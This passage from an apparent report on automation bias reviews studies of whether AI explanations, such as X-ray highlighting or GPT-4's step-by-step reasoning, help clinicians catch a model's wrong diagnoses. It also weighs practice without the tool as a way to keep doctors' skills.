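An explanation could in principle lower f without raising r by helping users tell good advice from bad. In the best-known test of a biased tool, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A biased model, which for example tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, their accuracy was 9.1 points lower than without AI. The small difference between the two results could be due to chance, so the highlighting did not clearly protect the clinicians from the bias.

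Language models can give reasons in words, which a doctor may find easier to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of advice from GPT-4 on 101 radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. GPT-4 is an old model by current standards.

| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they repeated a wrong diagnosis |
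|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors, but their figures don't clearly support that. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning repeated wrong diagnoses as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Some of the gain must come from better advice, since the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers compared only cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the advantage of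 step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. However, that comparison left out the cases in which the format had most affected the advice.

The 80% figure for ranked lists is surprising, because a list of alternatives should remind a doctor to consider them. Perhaps seeing five plausible diagnoses made the search look complete. Whatever the reason, showing users more options can leave them more dependent on the tool's first suggestion.

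*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why results vary so much. In the study, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, and some of them saw which features had influenced each recommendation. Perceived transparency directly reduced how often people gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice. But it also made the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with following more of its wrong advice. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people adopted correct advice.

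The researchers varied the explanations at random but measured trust and responsibility without varying them, so those two links could reflect other differences between people. If the account is right, an explanation helps most when users check it against the case and does harm when they treat its presence as a sign of quality. Employers could then get more from explanations by making clear that users remain responsible and giving them time to check.

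### Practice without the tool

All of these remedies depend on users being able to recognise an error when they look. Practising without the tool may protect that skill, and so may the tool's design, as with the guided tutor. But none of the trials described here tested whether scheduled practice keeps professionals able to catch a tool's mistakes.

Practice on live cases without the tool leads to more wrong decisions in those cases. In the earlier example of a hospital with 10,000 cases a year, skilled doctors made 89 wrong decisions with the tool and would have made 1,000 without it. Switching it off for 5% of cases would add about 46 wrong decisions a year. Losing their skills would add 99, so the practice would be worthwhile only if it prevented at least about half of that increase.

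Doctors can practise on old cases with known outcomes without affecting any patient's treatment. These cases also provide the feedback that daily work often lacks. A hospital could present some of them without the tool's output, so that doctors exercise their own judgement, and others with an output that it knows is wrong. It could then measure how many of these errors the doctors catch, and whether they miss more of them for one group of patients.
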